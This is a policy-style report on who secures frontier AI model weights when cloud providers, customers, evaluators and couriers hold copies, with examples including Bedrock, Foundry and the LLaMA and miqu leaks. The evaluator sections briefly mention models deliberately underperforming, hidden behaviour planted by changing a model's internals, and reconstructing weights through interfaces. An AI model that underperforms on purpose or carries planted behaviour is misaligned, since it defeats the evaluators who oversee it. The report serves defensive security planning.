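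Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) defines a model provider as a party that develops, trains and distributes models. Cloud providers supply the underlying infrastructure, and Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) makes them responsible for controlling risks "in the cloud services they provide". Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a newsletter guide to the first version of the AICM, says that the matrix's ownership column assigns some controls to the model provider and some to the AI customer, and marks others as shared.

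Bregkou, who works for the CSA, also compared the matrix's 247 controls with public frameworks. She found no counterpart for 110 of them in the AI risk frameworks of NIST, the US standards body, and none for 85 in the EU's AI Act. She says the gap is expected, since those documents deal with AI-specific risks and leave data centres and similar infrastructure to others. A developer that followed only those documents would therefore find little about the machines that hold its weights.

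### Physical access, administrator access and logs

Three kinds of control matter especially for weights: keeping people away from the servers, limiting who can administer the host (the physical machine and its hypervisor), and recording every read of the weight file.

Physical access is the easiest responsibility to assign because it falls to whoever runs the building. ISO/IEC 27017 adds no cloud-specific advice on secure areas and refers readers to the general catalogue. In a FedRAMP matrix, the agency normally has no physical access duties because the provider or an underlying provider handles them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CCM Video Series* (2025) describes fifteen data centre controls and makes cloud providers "exclusively responsible" for that area. The developer is responsible for checking the provider's work, which it can do by asking for an audit report, but it can't post its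 own guards.

Administrator access is less simple because the developer's administrators manage its accounts, while the provider's administrators maintain the host. ISO/IEC 27017 advises the customer to use strong authentication, such as a second login factor, for its own cloud administrators, and advises the provider to support it. The provider applies the general rules on privileged access to its own staff. FedRAMP's access controls divide in much the same way. A provider may mark such a control as "shared" even though each party manages only its own people and neither checks the other's.

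The CSA's older Cloud Controls Matrix goes slightly further, with a control that lets customers take part in granting certain high-risk administrator roles. Bregkou says the AI version contains all of the older matrix. A developer could use this control to insist on approving anyone who gets deep access to the hosts running its model. But it applies only to roles that both parties have agreed on, and only "where applicable", so the developer has no say if the provider never agrees to list any roles.

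Logging is the hardest to divide. Under ISO/IEC 27017, the customer decides what it needs to record and checks that the service can record it, and the provider supplies the means. In a FedRAMP matrix, the provider typically logs its infrastructure and the agency logs its own users. This is sensible for most events, but someone can read a model's weights at several levels:

- A program can request the file from a storage service, which records the request if the customer has turned on that kind of logging.
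- A process on the developer's machine can open the file, and the operating system can record that.
- Someone who controls the hypervisor can copy the machine's memory after the weights have loaded. This leaves no file-read record, and only the provider is in a position to log it.

A developer with complete logs of the first two kinds could therefore believe it had recorded every read, even though it had no record of the third kind. General lists of security controls don't help much here. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, includes audit logging, privileged accounts and physical security in its guidelines for cloud providers. A customer might conclude from this that the provider handles logging, but the provider can't know which of the developer's engineers had a good reason to open the file.

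### The developer rents machines and runs the model

In the first of three common arrangements, the developer is an ordinary cloud customer. Anthropic works this way in two services it launched with cloud companies in 2026.

AWS (2026) announced Claude Platform on AWS in May. Anthropic operated the service and, at the time, processed customers' data outside AWS's security boundary. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the company now runs the model and stores customers' content on AWS infrastructure, although it might still do this elsewhere for workspaces created before 18 September 2026. AWS supplies the login system, access control and billing.

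Anthropic also writes that the models run on "Anthropic-managed infrastructure". Both descriptions can be true, since AWS can own a machine that Anthropic manages. But a customer who read only the second could easily assume that the weights were in Anthropic's own building. The word "managed" indicates who runs the software, but not who has physical access to the server.

The other service is Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications. It offers Claude in two forms, which Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* calls "Hosted on Azure" (Microsoft's cloud) and "Hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic operates both. Microsoft adds that Anthropic is the data processor (the company that handles customers' data on their behalf) and provides the service level agreement, which covers matters such as uptime. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* likewise describes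 Anthropic as the operator and data processor. So if a fault in Microsoft's data centre takes down the Azure-hosted model, the customer's uptime agreement is still with Anthropic.

In the Azure-hosted version, content flagged by Anthropic's safety systems stays on Azure, where Anthropic can review it. Operational data that excludes prompts and answers, such as safety scores and usage figures, goes to Anthropic's own systems. Customers can track their own usage through Azure's monitoring tools. The documentation covers all of this but not who at Microsoft could access the weights. Microsoft controls the buildings and presumably the software beneath Anthropic's, so the usual division of responsibility for rented machines probably applies.

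Azure hosts some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, while the Fable and Mythos models run only on what Anthropic calls its own infrastructure. This keeps some of Anthropic's most closely controlled weights out of one more company's data centres, though the reason may be capacity or timing rather than security.

A service's address does not reliably show where its weights are. In July, InfoQ (2026) quoted Radubogdan, who explained that Anthropic's Azure-hosted models were deployed in Sweden but that "inference can happen anywhere" under the standard option. InfoQ noted that a request sent to the Swedish address might run in the United States. The machine that answers a request must have the weights in memory, so the weights are held at every site to which the service can route requests.

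The phrase "shared responsibility" can also be misleading, because it can be accurate without identifying who guards the model. Karnam Venkata Rajeswari (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, used it to describe Claude in Foundry when answering a question about customers' prompts. This was in April 2026, before Azure hosting began, when Anthropic ran the models on its own infrastructure and Microsoft handled identity, billing and the interface.

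### The cloud provider runs a copy and sells access

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models from several companies, the developer delivers the model and AWS runs it.

According to its documentation, AWS keeps a "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in every region where Bedrock operates. After delivery, Bedrock copies all of the developer's inference and training software into those accounts. The Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts, and the developer cannot access them.

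An earlier version of Bedrock left slightly more responsibility with the developer. Each developer uploaded its models to an escrow account, and Bedrock's inference account had permission to call them from there, according to AWS documentation quoted in a 2024 reply on AWS's help forum, *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*. Developers could not see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts in either version.

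Running the model in multiple regions also creates more copies of the weights. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists 27 AWS regions in which customers can call Claude. AWS can route many of those requests elsewhere, so a listed region may not hold the weights. But in seven regions AWS can process a request without sending it elsewhere, so each of those presumably holds at least one copy. Even if the developer delivered a single file, how AWS runs the service determines how many copies exist and in which countries.

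Anthropic uses "zero operator access" to mean that its own staff cannot get into Bedrock's infrastructure, and so cannot read the weights there. AWS uses the phrase for a stricter condition. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that AWS's own operators also cannot sign in to the machines that run Mantle, a newer system for running models on Bedrock. Mantle omits the usual remote login tools and accepts only signed software updates. The services that handle the weights also produce attestations, which are signed hardware reports of what software a machine is running.

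If this works as described, it protects weights on a running machine from most AWS employees. But AWS promises this protection for customer data, meaning prompts and answers, and mentions the weights only in passing. AWS doesn't explain who can read the stored model files or whether developers receive the attestations. Somebody has to approve and sign the updates, and a malicious update with a valid signature could presumably copy the weights.

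The Mantle post also describes only part of the service. Customers can reach Claude on Bedrock through two addresses, and Mantle is the system behind one of them. Anthropic's documentation lists Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as available only through the other. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* claims zero operator access for all of Bedrock, with exceptions for detecting abuse. It makes this claim briefly and in general terms, whereas the Mantle post explains how the restriction works.

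Customers can read records of their own requests in AWS's logging tools. AWS says it also logs, monitors and audits any access by its staff to systems that store or process customer data. A developer that wanted to know who had accessed the machines running its model would therefore have to ask AWS.

A dispute in June 2026 showed that this can be negotiated. The version of AWS's *Data retention* then in force required customers using the new Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock to let AWS keep their data and share it with the model's developer. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ (2026), argued that this destroyed the main reason for using Bedrock, which was to have a neutral party between companies and model developers.

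AWS no longer shares prompts and answers for Fable 5 and 5.1 with the developer. According to the current version of AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps them for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review them because the developer requires human review as a condition of access. The developer still decides that someone must check for misuse, but it has to trust AWS to do so.

Google Cloud also sells access to Claude, which it describes as a managed service with no machines for the customer to run. According to SecurityBrief, Google's platform provisions computers and handles scaling and failover, and customers use Google's ordinary access controls and logging tools. These descriptions are for buyers, who mainly want to know what work the service saves them. They suggest that Google operates the machines, but they don't establish which Google or Anthropic employees can read the weights, or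 which logs Anthropic receives.

InfoQ describes OpenAI's models on Azure as first-party products, meaning that Microsoft runs the inference and customers' data stays within Azure. Some customers prefer this. InfoQ quotes Gregor Beuster, an engineer, as saying that companies find OpenAI's models "much easier to get approved" than Claude on Foundry, and that having Anthropic as the operator would cause friction in German businesses. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to customers who need certain government or health approvals, including FedRAMP's High level, or who want AWS to be the only company processing their data.

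Customers' privacy rules encourage developers to give up control of their weights. A bank that wants fewer companies to see its prompts will naturally choose a service run by the cloud provider it already uses. It has no reason to ask whether this makes the weights easier or harder to steal.

### The model runs on the customer's premises

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a third arrangement, common in finance, healthcare and government, in which the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. If that environment is in the customer's own building, the customer becomes responsible for physical security. Dell Technologies' *Facility security*, part of the documentation for a service that Dell installs at customers' sites, is typical. It makes the customer responsible for securing the facility and recommends measures such as locked cabinets,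 biometric readers and cameras.

Dell's wording is not about AI, and the risks are different when a customer holds model weights. A hospital that fails to lock its cabinets usually risks its own patients' records. If the cabinet holds a closed frontier model, the hospital risks the developer's asset, and possibly the safety of people with no connection to either. The hospital may have no experience defending anything a foreign intelligence agency would want.

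The three controls fall to different parties in the three arrangements:

| Control | Developer rents machines | Cloud provider runs a copy | Customer's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Customer |
| Administrator access to the host | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Customer, unless the supplier has locked the equipment |
| Logging of reads | Developer for its own systems, cloud provider for the layers beneath | Cloud provider | Customer, who may or may not send the logs to the developer |

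The developer appears in only one row, and only in the first arrangement. In the other two arrangements, it can set requirements for the weights, but others carry out all the controls. A government site with no outside network connection is an extreme case, because the developer cannot monitor the logs in real time even if the customer is willing to share them.

### When the developer is the supplier

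The usual shared-responsibility table assumes that the customer owns the valuable information and the provider looks after it. On Bedrock, that is true of the customer's prompts, but the weights come from a third company, the model's developer. Under AWS's general rule, customers are responsible for their content. The rule doesn't address the developer, which supplies AWS with part of a product.

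Supply-chain security normally protects the buyer from a careless or malicious supplier, so companies that buy software send their suppliers questionnaires and ask for evidence. Zhou and colleagues take the buyer's view in their survey of 120 studies of AI models sold as services. They define the provider as the party that "owns or licenses the model" and treat suppliers of model files as an indirect, upstream group. The upstream attacker they describe plants a hidden behaviour in a model or uses the model to break into the provider's machines. They also consider dishonest providers that might read customers' data, quietly substitute a different model or misreport usage. Neither set of threats includes a provider that steals or loses its supplier's weights.

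Commercial pressure can also make a cloud provider very good at protecting customer data without making it equally good at protecting weights, though many of the same defences help with both. Bedrock's customers will complain, and perhaps leave, if their prompts leak, but if the weights leak, their service will probably continue as before. The losses fall on the developer and on anyone harmed by the stolen model, and the public has no contract with AWS.

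The CSA's matrix handles this better than a two-column table because it treats the model provider as a separate party. One company can still fill several roles. On Bedrock, AWS supplies the infrastructure and runs the service that loads the model, while Google does both and also trains its own models. An assessor has to decide which roles apply to each service before the ownership column is of much use.

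A responsibility table for this arrangement would need rows that the usual one lacks, specifying who approves a new copy in another region, who can open the stored files, who tells the developer about suspicious access, and who confirms deletion when the developer withdraws a model. The developer can't enter the deployment accounts, so it would depend on AWS for all four.

Developers have some influence because AWS needs their models. Besides human review, Anthropic decides which Bedrock customers may use Claude with no data retention, and its documentation implies that very large increases in a customer's usage limits need its approval. These conditions concern how customers use the model. A developer could set similar conditions on storage, staff access and logs, but it would have to write them into its agreement with the cloud provider because none of the standard documents includes them.

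### What falls between the columns

The *AI Security Shared Responsibility Model*, a public template for dividing security tasks, warns that without clear ownership such tasks "become nobody's responsibility". It proposes a clearer table of tasks, which helps when somebody has forgotten one. The main objection to shared responsibility is that even a complete table can leave nobody answerable for a theft, because it assigns responsibility for tasks rather than outcomes.

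Suppose a developer rents machines from a cloud provider, and both do everything assigned to them in their table of responsibilities. In one month, the provider logs 400 maintenance sessions on the hosts, all with valid work orders. The developer logs and reviews 9,000 reads of its weight file, all from approved accounts. Three of those reads came from a machine that should have been idle because it was under maintenance. This is visible only when the two logs are compared, and the table assigns that job to neither party. When the weights turn up elsewhere, both parties can show that they did their assigned work.

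Audits can miss the same gap. The CSA's guidelines for model providers require each provider to audit its systems "according to their specific scope of responsibility", and ask independent assessors to concentrate on the components, processes and data within that scope. Limiting the scope is reasonable, since an auditor hired by the developer can't normally inspect AWS's buildings. But separate clean audits of the developer and the cloud provider don't show that their parts of the system work together.

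The UK's rule for information asset owners would still keep the developer accountable. That works fairly well for rented machines, where the developer can at least see its own logs and move its weights elsewhere. The rule seems harsher on a developer whose model is on Bedrock, where it can't read the logs and could lose a large share of its business customers if it refused to deliver a model.

Cloud providers can fairly argue that responsibility should be divided because a party can only secure what it controls. AWS can't tell which Anthropic engineers need access to a file, and Anthropic can't check badges at an AWS data centre. If both were responsible for everything, each might reasonably assume that the other was handling a given task.

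Mantle is a more ambitious response, meant to prevent operators from signing in to machines. If it works, there are no maintenance logins to compare with the developer's records, and that part of the gap disappears. This is better than making someone responsible for the gap, because it doesn't rely on anyone remembering to check. However, the account of Mantle comes from AWS's own engineers, including its lead engineer, and they report no outside test. Zhou and colleagues found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without the provider's cooperation. A developer in the supplier's position has the same problem, since it can't install protections in an account it isn't allowed to enter.

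Outside enforcement could make somebody answerable even where the technology falls short. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and healthcare. They found that oversight bodies had set these up in the belief that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The report sketches three possible regimes for AI:

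- The government would set mandatory standards for developers of high-risk models, with inspections, penetration tests and penalties, and could suspend a developer's operations.
- An extension of FedRAMP would authorise developers for federal use after an assessment by a third party, and the government could suspend or revoke that authorisation.
- An industry body would certify developers that volunteered, and could withdraw the certificate.

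Mitch and colleagues expect the mandatory regime to provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden. They rate the FedRAMP extension in the middle on both, partly because developers that didn't want federal business could ignore it.

All three regimes apply to developers. An inspector who found a weakness in how a cloud provider stored a model would therefore raise it with the developer, and the developer would need a contractual right to make the provider fix it.

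## How duties pass to contractors, evaluators and partners

A developer that can't enter a holder's building has to rely on the holder's promises. It usually gets them through flow-down, a contract term that requires a contractor to meet a security duty and impose the same duty on its subcontractors. Governments, privacy regulators and card companies have used versions of this term for years, mostly to protect information much less dangerous than a frontier model's weights.

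### A requirement passes through three companies

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator a copy of its weights for a few weeks of testing. The evaluator has no suitable machines, so it rents some from a hosting company. The developer's vice-president for models, the information asset owner, requires two people to approve every export of the file. The requirement and the proof that everyone is meeting it would ideally travel like this:

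1. The developer writes the requirement into the testing agreement. The agreement also obliges the evaluator to ask before giving the file to anyone else, and to bind them to the same requirement.
2. The evaluator names the hosting company, and the developer approves or refuses it.
3. The evaluator puts the requirement into its contract with the hosting company.
4. The hosting company shows the evaluator evidence of compliance, such as an audit report. The evaluator passes this to the developer with evidence about its own staff and systems.
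5. If the hosting company discovers a breach, it tells the evaluator, which tells the developer, which tells any authority that the law specifies.
6. When the testing ends, the developer orders deletion, and each company confirms it to the one above.

Step 3 is often the weakest. The hosting company makes its promise to the evaluator, so the developer normally can't enforce it unless the contract gives the developer that right. A small evaluator may also be unable to change a large hosting company's standard terms, so it might accept a general promise of "appropriate access controls" in place of two-person approval, and the developer might not notice.

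Step 5 can be slow. If each contract allows 72 hours for notice, the developer may hear of a breach six days after the hosting company discovers it. A thief limited to ten megabits per second needs more than nine days to take a one-terabyte file. If the hosting company noticed the theft after one day but did nothing to stop it, and each notice went out at its deadline, the thief would have about three-quarters of the file by the time the developer heard. If the hosting company had to tell the developer directly within 24 hours, the thief would have about a fifth. Requiring the hosting company to cut the connection before reporting the breach would be better still.

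### How existing rules handle the chain

Control SA-9 in SP 800-53, the US federal catalogue of controls, covers outside providers. According to CSF Tools' *SA-9*, which reproduces the text, an organisation must require its providers to meet its security requirements, document who oversees them, and monitor their compliance continuously. The organisation has "no direct control" over how a provider carries out the controls, but responsibility for managing the risk stays with its authorizing officials, the senior people who accept the risk of running a system.

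SA-9 has optional additions that would suit model weights. They let an organisation keep exclusive control of the encryption keys, check the integrity of its information while a provider holds it, and restrict where the provider stores it. According to CSF Tools, none of these are in NIST's baselines, the standard sets of controls for systems of different importance, so a developer would have to ask for them. Exclusive control of the keys would protect a backup well but would do much less for a copy that the provider runs.

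NIST's *SP 800-53* tells an organisation that has a breach to give incident information to its supplier and to others in the supply chain. It also suggests covering this reporting in information-exchange agreements. A holder of model weights that doesn't follow *SP 800-53* has to report a breach to the developer only if an agreement or law requires it. Under another optional control, organisations compare incident information with outside partners. A developer and a cloud provider could use this control to compare their logs, a job that tends to be assigned to neither when their responsibilities are listed as separate tasks in a table.

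**CMMC.** The US Defense Department requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow SP 800-171, a shorter NIST catalogue. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme checks that they do. Level 1 covers federal contract information, non-public information provided or created under a government contract. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government must protect although it isn't secret. SecurityMetrics, a compliance company, counts 15 practices at Level 1 and 110 at Level 2.

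CMMC has relied mainly on self-assessment since November 2025, but applicable contracts will start to require Level 2 assessments by an accredited outside company on 10 November 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Level 3 requirements, which government assessors check, will follow in November 2027, and full implementation in November 2028, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

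According to Morgan Lewis, the DoD cybersecurity certification requirements apply only to subcontractors that process, store or transmit the protected information. Under the regulation, a subcontractor that handles controlled unclassified information for a Level 3 contractor must reach at least Level 2, confirmed by an external assessment, so it can be held to a lower standard than the contractor. Contractors post their results and a yearly affirmation of compliance in a government database, according to Fenwick's *A Contractor’s Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements*.

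The department's incident-reporting rules avoid the relay in step 5. Contractors must report incidents to the department within 72 hours. Subcontractors also report directly to the department, and they give the report's reference number to the company above them. A developer could likewise require every holder of its weights, however far down the chain, to report incidents directly to it.

However, CMMC would rarely protect a commercial model. CUI is information that the government holds, or that someone creates or holds on its behalf. Weights that a developer trained for its own business wouldn't normally qualify, although a version trained further on CUI might. A defence contractor could therefore get a perfect score on its Level 2 assessment while keeping a developer's weights on a server that the assessors never examined.

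**GDPR Article 28.** The EU's data protection regulation distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 28, the controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. The processor must follow documented instructions, allow audits, and delete or return the data when its service ends. It needs the controller's written authorisation to hire a sub-processor, which must accept the same data protection obligations. If the sub-processor fails to meet them, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller. A processor must report a breach to the controller without undue delay, and the controller generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator.

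Article 28 also sets out when an outside custodian becomes an owner, which OCTAVE Allegro left open. A processor that decides for itself why and how to use the data counts as a controller for that use. By analogy, an evaluator that tests the weights as instructed would remain a custodian, but if it used them to build its own product, it would take on an owner's duties and also break its agreement.

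The analogy is limited because the regulation protects people whose data others hold, and model weights are not personal data merely because they are valuable. European data protection authorities have said that some models can contain personal data from their training. The regulation would apply to those models, but to protect the people in the training data.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that handle card data. Requirement 12.8 tells a business to list its service providers, investigate them before hiring them, check their compliance at least once a year, and record which party handles each requirement. The business also needs a written agreement in which the provider acknowledges responsibility for the card data in its care. Requirement 12.9 obliges the provider to give that acknowledgement and to supply information about its compliance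 when customers ask.

The written acknowledgement serves the same purpose as the acceptance that makes a holder a custodian in OCTAVE Allegro, and an assessor can ask to see it. The standard also covers any provider that could affect the security of card data, even if the provider never stores any. Hiring a compliant provider doesn't make the business compliant.

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, includes a group of controls on suppliers. Under these, an organisation should identify the risks, put security requirements into its agreements, have suppliers pass those requirements on through their own supply chains, and review the service as it changes. The guidance suggests terms on subcontracting, incident notification, audits, and the return or destruction of information. It is easy to adapt to weights because it applies to any kind of information.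 But as guidance, it gives a developer no rights against a supplier that hasn't agreed to it.

| Rules | Who sets the requirement | Who proves compliance | Who reports a breach, and to whom | Who stays answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, SA-9 | The organisation using the service | Provider, with monitoring by the organisation | Provider to the organisation, if their agreement says so | The organisation's authorizing official |
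| CMMC and SP 800-171 | Defense Department | Each contractor, by self-assessment or outside assessment | Each contractor and subcontractor to the department | Each contractor for its own compliance, and the one above for passing the duty on |
| GDPR Article 28 | The law and the controller | Processor to controller | Sub-processor to processor, processor to controller, controller to regulator | Controller, with the processor liable for its sub-processors |
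| PCI DSS 12.8 and 12.9 | Card industry | Provider to its customer, which checks yearly | As the agreement and card companies' rules require | The business that hired the provider |
| ISO/IEC 27002 | The organisation buying the service | Supplier, as agreed | Supplier to the organisation, as agreed | The organisation, for managing the supplier |

Under all five, the party that hands over the information remains answerable for how it chose and supervised the recipient. They differ more in the consequences for the recipient. European regulators can fine a processor directly, and the Defense Department can refuse a contractor further work. Under SA-9 or ISO/IEC 27002, a careless provider answers mainly to its customer.

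A developer can copy the wording of Article 28 into an agreement, but the agreement won't have a regulator to enforce it. Mitch and colleagues compared security regimes in several American industries and found more frequent security gaps where verification or enforcement was weak. When duties are passed down through private contracts, both tend to be weak, especially if the developer badly wants the contractor's services.

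### What evaluators need to reach

The easiest way to avoid passing security duties to a third party is not to hand over the weights. Evaluators often say they need "access" to a model, which could mean anything from sending it questions to keeping a copy on their own servers.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three levels. Each level combines a depth of access to the model with an amount of background information and a length of time. At AL1 (black-box access), evaluators can send requests to the model, including versions without safety training, and read the answers. At AL2 (grey-box access), they can also train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At AL3 (white-box access), they can examine and change the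 model's internal workings as it runs.

The kinds of evaluation they discuss need different depths of access:

| Purpose of the evaluation | What the evaluator needs | How the weights can stay with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding dangerous abilities through questions | Answers, ideally also from a version without safety training | Ordinary interface |
| Testing the filters around the model | The ability to turn filters on and off | Special interface |
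| Measuring abilities with less random error | Probabilities of possible next words | Special interface |
| Finding abilities that further training brings out | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | The developer's machines do the training |
| Finding hidden behaviour, or deliberate underperformance, from the model's internals | Activations (the intermediate numbers a model produces) and gradients (which show how changes would affect its output) | Special interface, or testing at the developer's site |

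None of these evaluations strictly requires a copy of the weights on the evaluator's machines. Charnock and colleagues say that interfaces and on-site testing can reduce the risks of deep access because the weights never leave the developer's servers. Their claim is partly a prediction, because when they wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models. Researchers doing unfamiliar work through a developer's interface would probably find a few experiments impractical.

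An evaluator may have a better reason to want its own copy of the weights when it needs to keep secrets from the developer. A government team could reveal classified questions about weapons by sending them to the developer's servers. An evaluator might also worry that the developer will recognise its tests and prepare the model for them. Testing on the evaluator's own machines solves both problems, but the developer then has to trust the evaluator's security.

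Interfaces can also leak information about a model. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used next-word probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and they warn that access to activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. Reconstruction is harder than copying a file, and a developer can limit the number and type of requests, but the developer still needs to know who is using a white-box interface.

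The level names could cause confusion in contracts because AL3 has been described in two different ways. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopts the same three levels but describes AL3 as full access to the weights and much else. Charnock and colleagues' list for AL3 includes activations, gradients and custom training, but not a readable weight file. If an agreement promised "AL3 access" without further detail, the evaluator could reasonably expect a file that the developer did not intend to provide.

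The risk of a leak grows with the time an evaluator holds a copy of the weights, but longer tests are usually better. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, whereas Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. If an evaluator holding a copy has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, spread evenly, the chance over four weeks is about 0.4 per cent. That is a good argument for lending a copy rather than giving it permanently, provided that the evaluator deletes it afterwards. A forgotten backup would still carry the risk of 5 per cent a year, and nobody would be monitoring it.

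### Who secures an evaluation

Hurel and colleagues, funded by Google, drew on three workshops in late 2025 and on consultations, with 39 experts in all. They considered companies and independent researchers that test closed models, but not government regulators. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. It rates the risk of theft as high for reading a model's internals and medium for ordinary queries, since an evaluator could use the answers to those queries to train an imitation. They consider permission to change the internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, because it lets someone plant hidden behaviour or remove safeguards.

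They then suggest technical, procedural and contractual groups of controls for each of seven risks. Of these 21 groups, they assign 8 to the developer and 13 to the developer and evaluator jointly. The introduction mentions controls for which evaluators are responsible, but the table assigns none to the evaluator alone.

It makes sense for the developer to do the technical security work if the weights stay with it. It can run a secure environment that blocks exports, issue logins that expire automatically, and shut the environment down when the test ends. This makes less sense if the evaluator has a copy, because the developer can't install software on the evaluator's servers or change the locks on its doors. Someone at the evaluator then has to accept the technical work as a custodian.

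Joint measures against theft include reviewing session logs, screening staff and destroying data. Two organisations can do all of these together, but each may assume that the other has checked whether a particular researcher still needs access. An agreement should name one person to do each task and another to check it, which is probably more useful than adding general language about mutual cooperation.

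More surprisingly, the table of controls has no row for manipulation of a model, although Hurel and colleagues treat it as a separate risk and rate it high for anyone who can change the model's internals. Some controls in other rows would help, such as keeping fine-tuning in an isolated environment. A developer could also bar anything an evaluator has altered from returning to the production system, and compare its own copy with a trusted reference before release.

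A company can endanger a model without holding any of it. Hurel and colleagues describe how attackers in 2025 stole login tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft, and used them to take large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems. A flow-down clause that covered only companies storing or processing the weights could leave out a supplier like Salesloft. A clause that used the PCI DSS test, whether a provider could affect security, would include it.

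Many evaluators are small organisations that would struggle to meet strict security requirements. If a developer demands the defences of an intelligence agency before it shares anything, it will have very few evaluators, perhaps only those it finds agreeable. Hurel and colleagues warn that security concerns already lead developers to restrict access, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. The fairest solution is for the developer to provide and pay for a secure place to work, so that evaluators can test a model whatever their budget. However, this leaves the evaluator dependent on equipment controlled by the company it is judging.

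### Responsibility between sites

Weights shipped from a developer to a holder on a drive or tape are outside both organisations' premises while in transit. Control MP-5 in SP 800-53 covers the transport of such storage media. The version that FedRAMP publishes requires an organisation to protect media outside controlled areas, remain accountable for them, document the transport and let only authorised people carry it out. By default, then, the sender is responsible for the media in transit, even if it hired a courier.

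An optional addition requires an identified custodian while media are in transit. *MP-5(3) Custodians*, from myctrl.tools, explains that this gives the organisation a specific person to contact and hold accountable. One custodian can hand the media to another as long as it is always clear who has them. Recording the custodian as "the courier company" is poor practice, because a dozen employees may handle the parcel.

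Chain of custody is the record of those handovers. Open Security Architecture reproduces NIST's explanation that tracking transport helps to prevent and detect loss, destruction and tampering. For a drive of weights, a useful record would contain:

- the drive's serial number and the numbers on its tamper-evident seals
- a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short value that changes if anyone alters the contents
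- the name of each person who released or received the drive, with the time and place
- the condition of the seals at each handover, and any delay or change of route
- the name of whoever holds the decryption key, which should travel separately

A matching hash shows that the file arrived unaltered, but someone could still have copied it. A fast portable drive can copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes, at one gigabyte per second. If the file was unencrypted, a record showing that the drive left on Monday and arrived on Tuesday with its seals intact therefore gives only moderate assurance that nobody copied it.

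The parties should also agree on when responsibility passes. It is more sensible to pass it in two stages than all at once when the recipient signs for the drive, because a recipient without the key can lose the drive but can't do much with its contents. The recipient becomes responsible for the drive when it signs, and for the secrecy of the weights when the developer releases the key. The developer can then check the seals, the hash and the recipient's preparations before it releases the key, a step it can't reverse. The same arrangement works for a network transfer, where the telephone company carries only encrypted data.

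After the weights are moved on a drive, somebody still has that drive. Most people would choose a solid-state drive or removable USB media to move a large file quickly, but NIST classes both as resistant to sanitisation, meaning that ordinary methods may not remove everything from them. The last entry in the custody record should therefore name whoever destroyed the drive or every copy of the encryption key.

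### When recipients leaked the weights

Two well-known leaks began with copies that a developer had deliberately given to others.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and people began sharing them through BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't recall those people had already downloaded. In June, the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, criticising how the company had released the model. The next month, Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for general download.

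Hurel and colleagues classify the case as accidental exposure caused by human and technical errors and inadequate protection. That seems only partly right, since Meta sent out the copies on purpose and relied mainly on the licence to control them. Each approved researcher became a holder, but the public never learned which copy had leaked. With many holders, a leak is likely even if nearly everyone behaves well. If 100 recipients each have an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent.

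In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Testers noticed that it resembled the models of Mistral, a French AI company. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. He described it as a quantised and watermarked version of a model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 and distributed quite openly. He didn't name the customer or publish its agreement with Mistral, so outsiders can't tell which duties the employee broke. Mensch responded mildly, suggesting on the upload page that the user might credit Mistral.

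The compressed copy was still good enough for other people to use and build on. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the leak, but such a mark can't stop anyone from running the model. It is most useful as a deterrent, if recipients know about it and have something to lose.

Leaks like these show how little a developer can recover through a contract. It has to identify the recipient before it can sue, and the recipient has to be able to pay. Most small evaluators could not pay $78 million, RAND's figure for training GPT-4. Insurance might cover part of such a loss, but compensating the developer would not delete the leaked copies or compensate anyone later harmed by someone using the model.

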